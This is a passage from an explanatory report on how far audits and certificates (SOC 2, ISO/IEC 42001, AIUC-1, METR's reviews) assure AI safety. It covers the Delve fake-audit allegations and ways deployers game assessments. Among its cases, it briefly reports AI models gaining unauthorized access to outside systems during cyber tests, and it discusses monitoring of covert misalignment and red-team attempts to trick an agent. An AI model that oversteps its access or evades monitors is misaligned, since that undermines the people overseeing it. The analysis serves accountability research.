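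Certified firms have done better under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which requires an outside audit of how a firm manages its environmental effects but sets no limit on pollution. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after controlling for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance, and for the possibility that facilities which were improving anyway chose to get certified. Statistical corrections for that last problem depend on assumptions that are hard to check, but the contrast with Responsible Care suggests that an outside audit can help even when the penalties behind it are mild.

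### How a SOC 2 examination works

Software companies face a similar outside audit when a large American customer asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that only a licensed accounting firm can sign one.

If the company that sells the refund agent wants a report, it first chooses the scope, meaning which system the accountant will examine and against which of the Trust Services Criteria. The criteria have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. Processing integrity covers whether a system processes data accurately and with proper authorization. It is the category closest to checking whether the agent pays the right refunds, but the company can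 leave it out.

The company then lists its controls, the specific measures it claims to use to meet the criteria. For example, it might require a second engineer to approve every change to the agent before release. The criteria are general, so two companies can both get clean reports while doing quite different things.

A finished report combines the accountant's work with the company's own statements:

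| Part of the report | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The accountant | A conclusion on whether the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signed statement that its description and controls are as claimed |
| System description | The company | The product, the infrastructure behind it and the security measures |
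| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls; the accountant supplies the tests and results | What the accountant checked and any exceptions |
| Other information | The company | Comments that the accountant's opinion does not cover |

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. It could confirm that on 31 March the refund company had a sensible procedure for approving changes. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year, so the accountant would check that engineers had followed the procedure. Type 2 is much stronger evidence, because a company can write a procedure the day before an examination.

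Accountants rarely check everything that happened during the period. If the company made 400 changes, the accountant might pick 25 and ask for proof that someone approved each one. If the engineers had skipped approval for 20 of the 400, a random sample of 25 would have about a 27% chance of including none of them. If they had skipped half the approvals, the accountant would almost certainly notice. Sampling is therefore much better at catching frequent lapses than occasional ones, even though a single lapse may be enough to let an attacker in.

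The accountant finally gives an opinion. A clean ("unqualified") opinion means the description is fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects. An accountant who finds serious problems can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give any. A report with a clean opinion can still list exceptions the accountant thought minor, so a customer who reads only the opinion may miss them.

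A company with a clean opinion can still suffer a breach, and the opinion does not cover systems outside the scope or anything that happens after the period ends. Reports commonly leave out the controls of suppliers such as cloud hosts and refer the reader to the supplier's own report. They are also written on the assumption that customers handle some controls themselves, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. The refund agent could meet every security control in its report and still pay an impostor who claims to be the shop's manager. AI-specific certificates such as AIUC-1 are meant to cover failures like this.

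### The Delve allegations

All this assumes that the accountant does the work. In March 2026 DeepDelver, a pseudonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer of the start-up Delve, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that many of the company's customers had reports for which nobody had done that work. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes a company that had reached a valuation of $300 million and whose software automated compliance work by gathering evidence and preparing documents for audits. DeepDelver listed several AI companies among Delve's customers, including Lovable, Bland and Cluely.

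The accusations rest on a spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft audit reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, had already told customers that human error had made such a document public. Both sides therefore agree that the spreadsheet was Delve's but disagree about what it shows.

DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. The sentence came from the system description, where each company is supposed to describe itself. All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same tests and results. According to each, the company had suffered no security incidents, made no significant changes to key staff and lost no customers during the period.

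Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had supplied a description of its system. Others appeared to come from trial runs of a report generator and contained an auditor's opinion about a company called "sdf" or "g". IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports allegations that Delve's process marked controls as effective when evidence of access reviews, logging or incident-response tests was missing.

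DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's customers over the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient Certification for ISO 27001, an international security standard. DeepDelver also alleges that both firms operated from India behind American addresses where they had no real presence, and that they signed whatever Delve prepared. An auditor's location is not evidence of the quality of its work, but it would matter if Delve had told customers the firms were based elsewhere, as DeepDelver says it did, or if the people signing were not licensed to do so.

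The article accuses two more firms, Accorian and Glocert, on much weaker evidence. The case against Accorian rests mainly on one draft that had Accorian's cover and Accorp's licence number. The case against Glocert rests on company filings that show no trading in Britain, where the firm says it has its headquarters, but the filings don't show how it audits.

Delve denied the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that the company provided only software and draft documents, and that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and issued the final reports. Customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, which it described as established firms that other compliance platforms also use. Delve said the similarities were to be expected because most companies adopt a standard set of controls and the auditors supply the templates. It described the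 ready-made board minutes and policies as starting points for customers to edit.

Hundreds of small software companies that host their products with the same few cloud providers may well have similar controls, and an accountant may reasonably test them in the same way. But this does not explain why all 259 companies reported the same events. Even if each company had a generous 95% chance of getting through the period without losing a customer, the chance that all 259 did so would be about two in a million.

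An innocent explanation is that the drafts contained default wording that the auditors later corrected, so the final reports are the most important evidence. DeepDelver compared the draft and final versions for the payments company Ziina and found no difference except the signature, and says the same is true of Cluely and every other company in the spreadsheet. If so, the auditors made no corrections. Only their working papers could show whether they had tested anything before they signed.

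DeepDelver is not an entirely reliable source either. DeepDelver is anonymous, has a grievance against Delve and sometimes overstates the case. For example, DeepDelver first lists Lovable among the customers with identical reports, but later says that Lovable's report came from Prescient Assurance, which DeepDelver treats as a serious firm that Delve had misled. DeepDelver also acknowledges that one report in the leak was unusual, because Duos Edge, part of a publicly traded company, had written its own detailed system description. The controls and conclusions in that report were still the same as everyone else's. Duos Edge said that the examination covered all five categories of criteria, but according to DeepDelver, the tests in the report covered only security.

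Two weeks after Delve's first denial, Kaushik apologized to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, had halted all automation that touched audit work, and offered free repeat audits. He did not admit to fraud. He said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied its data for a smear campaign. If so, the attacker may have broken the law, but that would not make the documents false. Kaushik himself calls the spreadsheet "our audit tracking spreadsheet".

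The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, which Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* says that the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. Scape, another customer, argued in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed whether or not anyone had verified them properly. That is a fair point, but a worthless report leaves a company's customers with no evidence either way about its security.

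DeepDelver's account may be most useful on buyers, since here the author is admitting to misconduct. The author's company published a web page listing security measures it had never carried out, and adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week. Many large customers never opened its SOC 2 report and simply noted that it had one, so a genuine report and a fake one had the same value to them. Others asked to see the penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) and the latest risk assessment. The company had no penetration test to show and lost several deals.

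Customers who rely on an audit report usually don't know what the vendor paid for the audit. In Delve's case, knowing the price might have alerted them. DeepDelver says Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if everything else had cost nothing, $6,000 would pay the testers only $30 an hour.

### The lawsuits

The dispute reached the courts through a data breach. In late March 2026, hackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect to AI models. They released two malicious versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. The victims included Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI laboratories. Five groups of its contractors sued within a week, and one of the suits also seeks to hold Delve and LiteLLM liable (Newsham and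 Rollet, 2026, *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach*).

LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates through Delve, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's summary of the complaint. After the breach, LiteLLM left Delve and said it would recertify through a competitor. The contractors argue that Mercor relied on certificates based on fabricated evidence. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, lists another class action naming Delve, filed in California on 21 April. In April 2026 these claims were unproven, and no court had found Delve liable.

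Attackers steal credentials from properly audited companies too, and LiteLLM's publishing accounts may have been outside the scope of its report, so the breach does not prove that the certificates were false. The contractors would have to show that a real audit would probably have prevented the theft, or that Mercor would not have used LiteLLM without the certificates. They are also several steps removed from the audit. They chose to give their data to Mercor, but they had no say in Mercor's use of LiteLLM, LiteLLM's decision to hire Delve, or Delve's arrangement of the auditor.

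### Can peer review catch this?

American accounting firms typically undergo a peer review every three years, in which accountants from outside the firm examine a selection of its engagements. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers how to deal with the risks of high-volume SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The article does not mention Delve. The same journal had warned in February, before the leak was published, that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the credibility of SOC work.

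Carl Mayes, a vice president of the AICPA, said some firms were relying too heavily on outside platforms without applying the professional judgement that the standards require. Under the new guidance, reviewers ask what software a firm uses, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If they see signs of higher risk, they may select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Engagements whose reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are all identical do not meet professional standards. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work on 1 June and help them choose which engagements to examine.

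This is an improvement because a copied report can look good until someone compares it with another copy. According to the guidance, one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm copies all its reports, comparing any two will reveal the copying. If it copies only one in five, a random selection of five has about a 26% chance of including at least two copies. Reviewers can do better by choosing suspicious cases, such as engagements that finished implausibly fast.

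Checking timelines may remain useful for longer than comparing text. A firm could hide copying by having a language model reword each report at almost no cost, but it cannot honestly finish three months of observation in a week. Reviewers also examine the accountant's files rather than the client's systems, so they may find nothing wrong if a client fabricates a record of a board meeting and the accountant files it properly.

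The penalties are also mild. A firm with bad engagements may receive a deficiency in its peer review report and have to revise its quality procedures or pay an outsider to check completed work. By then customers may have relied on the firm's reports for years. Peer review does not cover platforms like Delve, which are not accounting firms, or the bodies that issue ISO 27001 certificates.

Even a perfect peer review system would only establish that accountants had done their job. Finding out whether vendors with clean reports suffer fewer breaches would require something like Edelman's comparison. If 3% of vendors without a report and 2% of those with one had a serious breach each year, a researcher would need about 3,800 vendors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The records would also have to be comparable. A vendor with good monitoring discovers breaches that a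 careless one never notices, so a simple count could make the safer vendors look worse. Insurers' claims records avoid part of that problem because they also show how much each breach cost.

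## What do current AI certificates and audits let the assessor see?

The company that sells the refund agent can buy certificates designed for AI as well as a SOC 2 report. Two of the best known are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents written by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models, also let outsiders review their work. Brundage and colleagues report that the laboratories usually negotiate a separate contract for each review, and that the public rarely sees the terms. The table compares the two certificates with one such review, which METR published in October 2026.

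| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | METR's review of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How a company manages its AI work | An AI agent and the controls around it | Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk |
| Access | Documents, records and staff | The working agent and evidence about its controls | The internal version of one risk report |
| How often | Every three years, with smaller yearly checks | Every year, with tests each quarter | Once |
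| Who sets the scope | The company | The company chooses the agent and the standard sets the requirements | Anthropic, through the report it wrote |
| What the public sees | The certificate | The certificate | The full review |

### Certifying the management

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to govern its AI. The company must assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, make someone responsible for dealing with them, check its own work and correct mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave out any of them if it explains why they do not apply.

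The certifier's auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. At the refund company, they would ask whether anyone had assessed the risk of paying impostors, who had accepted that risk, and what happened after the last bad refund. They would not pose as the shop's manager to see whether the agent paid them. If the company had measured a 2% failure rate and a manager had accepted it through the proper procedure, the company could get its certificate while the agent kept failing 2% of the time.

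The audit addresses hidden action, because the auditors return every year and a company that has stopped reading its logs may have trouble showing that it still reads them. The auditors also talk to staff, so they might learn of the failed test runs that the engineers left out of the file. But they see only a sample of the records, and their task is to check the company's procedures, so they could easily miss runs that nobody mentioned.

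Buyers usually see only the certificate, which describes its scope in a line or two. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from the assessment firm Schellman. It is evidence that Anthropic had an orderly way of managing AI risk, but it provides almost no evidence about whether its models would misbehave. An advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 over most newer schemes is that a companion standard published in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what its certifiers must know.

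### Testing the agent

AIUC-1 comes much closer to the buyer's concern because it calls for outside testers to try to get the agent to give harmful answers, invent facts or misuse its tools. The standard also has requirements for policies and technical safeguards. AIUC, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025.

The testers interact with the agent much as a determined customer would. If it refunds people just for claiming to be the manager, the testers can find out by making that claim themselves, without relying on what the company tells them. But they learn nothing from their tests about the agent's history or the company's plans for it.

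The AICPA and AIUC jointly offer the AIUC-1 certificate with a SOC 2 examination, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. The combination is sensible because an accountant can check whether engineers approved each change to the agent, and testers can check whether the approved agent gives money to impostors. Desai, whose firm sells this kind of work, calls the offering promising but adds that better methods do not guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence.

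### What 5,000 clean tests prove

Suppose testers try 5,000 times to make the refund agent pay out wrongly, and it never does. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>5000</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>5000</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%.

If an agent failed more than 0.06% of the time, testers would have a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 5,000 tests. If they see none, they can therefore put an upper bound of about 0.06% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that it is. An agent that fails 0.06% of the time will fail about 6,000 times in 10 million uses. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of tests, provided the agent passes them all, so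 testers would need about three million tests to bring it down to one in a million.

If the agent stays the same, four clean quarterly runs amount to 20,000 tests, and the bound falls to 0.015%. If the company changes the model every quarter, each version has passed only 5,000 tests, and its bound is still 0.06%.

An overall figure can also hide a weak spot. If the testers use 50 kinds of attack and try each 100 times, the bound for any one kind is about 3%. The overall figure can also mislead if the tests are not independent. Suppose testers get 5,000 tests by having a language model reword each of 100 attacks 50 ways. If the agent reacts the same way to every rewording of an attack, the testers learn no more than they would from the original 100, and the bound is again about 3%.

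All these bounds apply only to uses that resemble the tests. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 involves somebody posing as the shop's manager, and the agent pays half of these impostors. It would fail in 0.05% of conversations, or 5,000 times in 10 million. If the testers had drawn their 5,000 tests at random from real conversations, they would have had an 8% chance of seeing no failures. They would certainly have missed the problem if their tests included no impostors.

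The mismatch can also make the agent look worse than it is. If every test is an attack but only 1% of customers attack the agent, a 0.06% failure rate means about 60 successful attacks in 10 million uses. But this estimate assumes that attackers behave like testers. A thief who finds a trick that works will use it again and may sell it to others, so a weakness that testers had less than an even chance of finding could cause thousands of bad refunds.

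### Four levels of assurance

Testing a frontier laboratory's product misses much of the risk. A model can do harm before release, while the company's own engineers are using it, and thieves can steal even a model that behaves perfectly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

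Some auditors will be able to verify more than others, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust and how confident a reader can be in the findings.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, over a limited period | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
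| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | A near-term goal for the leading laboratories |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | More than AAL-2, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

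A scale like this would be useful because "audited" can mean a few weeks of testing or a year inside the company. It also limits what people should infer from an audit today, since even at AAL-2 a laboratory could mislead its auditor about something important. Reaching the upper levels will take new methods, possibly including secure hardware and cryptographic proofs.

The deep access that the paper recommends includes governance records and records of how the company uses its computing power. To protect secrets, a company might let a few members of the audit team read some documents on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper suggests that an AI system could summarize material too sensitive even for that. But if the company controlled the AI, the auditor would still have to trust the company for accurate summaries.

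Several of the paper's authors work at METR, AIUC and other organizations that would benefit from more auditing. This is a reason for caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but the levels are no less useful for describing an audit.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an assessor's conclusions depend on access. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, partly because they were not very good at acting covertly. The company also thought it very unlikely that training had given them a severe, undetected tendency to misbehave in many kinds of situations. If it was wrong about that, it expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent some of the harm.

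Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of this report for METR, and their best guess was also that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

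A pass/fail certificate would have recorded that METR agreed but not why, and METR's reasons matter just as much. If models are safe because they cannot do much harm, the finding lasts only until a more capable model arrives, whereas it might carry over to the next model if they were safe because Anthropic knew how to align them.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these persuaded METR's reviewers that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

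Withheld material does not always have this effect. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared drafts with and without redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because it tells readers whether the redacted material would have changed the result, without revealing that material.

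The October review was still seriously limited because Anthropic had written everything the reviewers read. An earlier case shows why that matters. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company drew on a survey about how people inside it used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

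METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the company's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A certifier with only the applicant's file would have had no good basis for passing the company, even though METR thought the conclusion was right. Anthropic planned to revise the report after the review. METR published its assessments of both versions and recommended the original one, so readers could see what the company had first submitted.

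METR's access improved a great deal under the employee-like arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff can use almost the same tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (Akinai, 2026). On Brundage and colleagues' scale, this looks more like AAL-2 than the October review did, though METR used the access to study one risk rather than to audit the whole company.

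METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. But Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

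METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. It also published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot judge it for themselves. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

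Better access for METR left the public more dependent on METR's judgement. In October, the reviewers had seen one document, and Anthropic had removed nothing from their review. In November, they had seen far more but could show readers much less of what had convinced them.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about these redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". As a compromise, a public body could read the full report in confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

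Deployers can also learn from outside assessment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts.

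In August, while Anthropic staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the earlier search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. If Anthropic had attested in July that there were only three incidents, it would have been honest but wrong. It found the mistake because it was preparing the files for outside review, before METR had examined them.

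### What governments ask for

The US federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

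The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

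This timetable requires companies to hire their auditors up to a month before the companies must have standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor might spend that month helping to write the standards. Desai warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is judging.

These commitments do not specify what the auditor may see. Desai adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by giving a specialist team full access to its systems, or by paying a consultancy to read its safety policies. Desai's firm would probably win business if the government required accredited assessors, but her description of what the accord omits is accurate.

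Competence is hard to define because frontier audits need several kinds of it. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Few firms are likely to be strong in both. An accounting firm might correctly confirm that a laboratory ran all its planned tests but not notice that the tests were too easy.

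Several states have gone further than the federal government. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes laws that Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of them. The main provisions are:

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access to the results, how long to keep them and what to publish |
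| California | SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verifiers |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting AI audits |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors |

Illinois has made audits mandatory, while California and Virginia are trying to ensure that auditors are competent. California's working groups still have to write their standards, so being on the state's register doesn't yet show that an auditor meets them. Virginia has asked for recommendations, and its legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois will have to find an auditor before the other two states have decided what makes an auditor competent.

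A yearly audit can also miss models that a developer introduces between audits. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or modified frontier model, but the developer writes that report itself.

California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), has a weak disclosure rule. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but they are not required to involve any. Readers can at least tell whether a developer used outside evaluators, so they have less need to guess what a developer's silence means.

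The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but in most cases the provider assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. Outside bodies mainly examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, for most systems until as late as December 2027. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its maker would not need to do even this self-assessment.

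The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their makers must evaluate them, reduce any large-scale ("systemic") risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require an outside audit. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search. Meta, which signed the White House accord, declined to sign the code.

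The European code is more specific than the White House accord about evaluators' access and competence. It calls for evaluators with expertise in the risk they are testing for, and for access that can include versions of a model with the fewest safeguards. Much still depends on what counts as "adequate", which the company initially decides. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator is understandable while evaluators are so scarce, but it also gives a reluctant company a reason not to search hard.

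The European Commission's AI Office can check the company's judgement. Under the Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses.

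## How can a deployer pass an assessment without being safe?

A deployer can get an unsafe system through an assessment by fabricating evidence, as Delve allegedly did for its customers, or by looking for a lenient assessor. Often it doesn't need to do either, because it usually has a say in what the assessor examines, which results the public sees, how the system is prepared for the tests, which version the assessor receives and what changes afterwards. In each of these areas, it can exploit knowing more than the assessor. Some deployers do so on purpose, while others make ordinary business decisions that have the same effect.

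### Choosing the scope

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether they need an assessment. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check every year how the software treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

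The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a manager gives to a score.

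For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided its software was exempt. The paper calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that should comply but don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had chosen not to use its hiring software for jobs in New York, which is a legitimate way to comply.

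The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the whole city. In a longer search with similar results, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) looked for every audit published by early November 2024 and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concluded that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

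The city would have learned more if it had required every large employer to file a short statement naming its hiring software and explaining any exemption it claimed. Officials could then have compared employers that use the same product and asked why only some of them had an audit. A similar rule for voluntary certificates would require the deployer to list everything its product can do and mark what the assessor did not examine. A retailer would then see that the certificate did not cover the refund agent's ability to change bank details.

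### Choosing which results to show

The main figure in a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the software selects 60 of 100 men and 51 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.51/0.60 = 0.85. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio complies as long as it publishes the figure.

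Employers have a good reason not to publish an audit with low ratios. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination suit. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports that the students found were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began. It did not answer the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the software.

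Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of 116 published audits. This is compatible with the students' figure because the students' reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of such reports will contain at least one low ratio. Employers were therefore willing to publish some bad figures. The evidence that they hid worse ones comes mainly from the auditors' interviews, which do not show how many audits went unpublished.

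A published audit can also leave out inconvenient data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets employers exclude particular periods if they disclose the exclusion. A bigger problem is that many applicants don't state their sex or race, which left gaps in 83% of the audits. Suppose another 30 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all were women, the ratio for women would be 0.65 if the software rejected them all and 1.04 if it selected them all. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that they resembled the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

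City officials did little to find missing or faulty audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the agency.

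*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the city took the 32 companies it reviewed from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. Its review therefore could not have found an employer that had hidden its audit. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that many employers were breaking the law. But because the agency waits for complaints and loses most of them, it would have little evidence whether or not violations were common.

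Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. WilmerHale defends companies in such cases and may gain clients by stressing the risk of enforcement, but the agency's budget did increase.

If the law had required auditors to register each audit with the city before starting it and to file the result directly, hidden audits could have been exposed from the start, because each would have been registered without a published report. The same rule would help with the refund agent, whose engineers gave the assessor only the run that passed. If the company had to register every test before running it, the assessor could ask for the other runs.

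### Preparing for a known test

AI companies have also been able to practise on the test itself. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts these votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests. The ranking influences the press and the AI industry, so a high place is valuable to a company.

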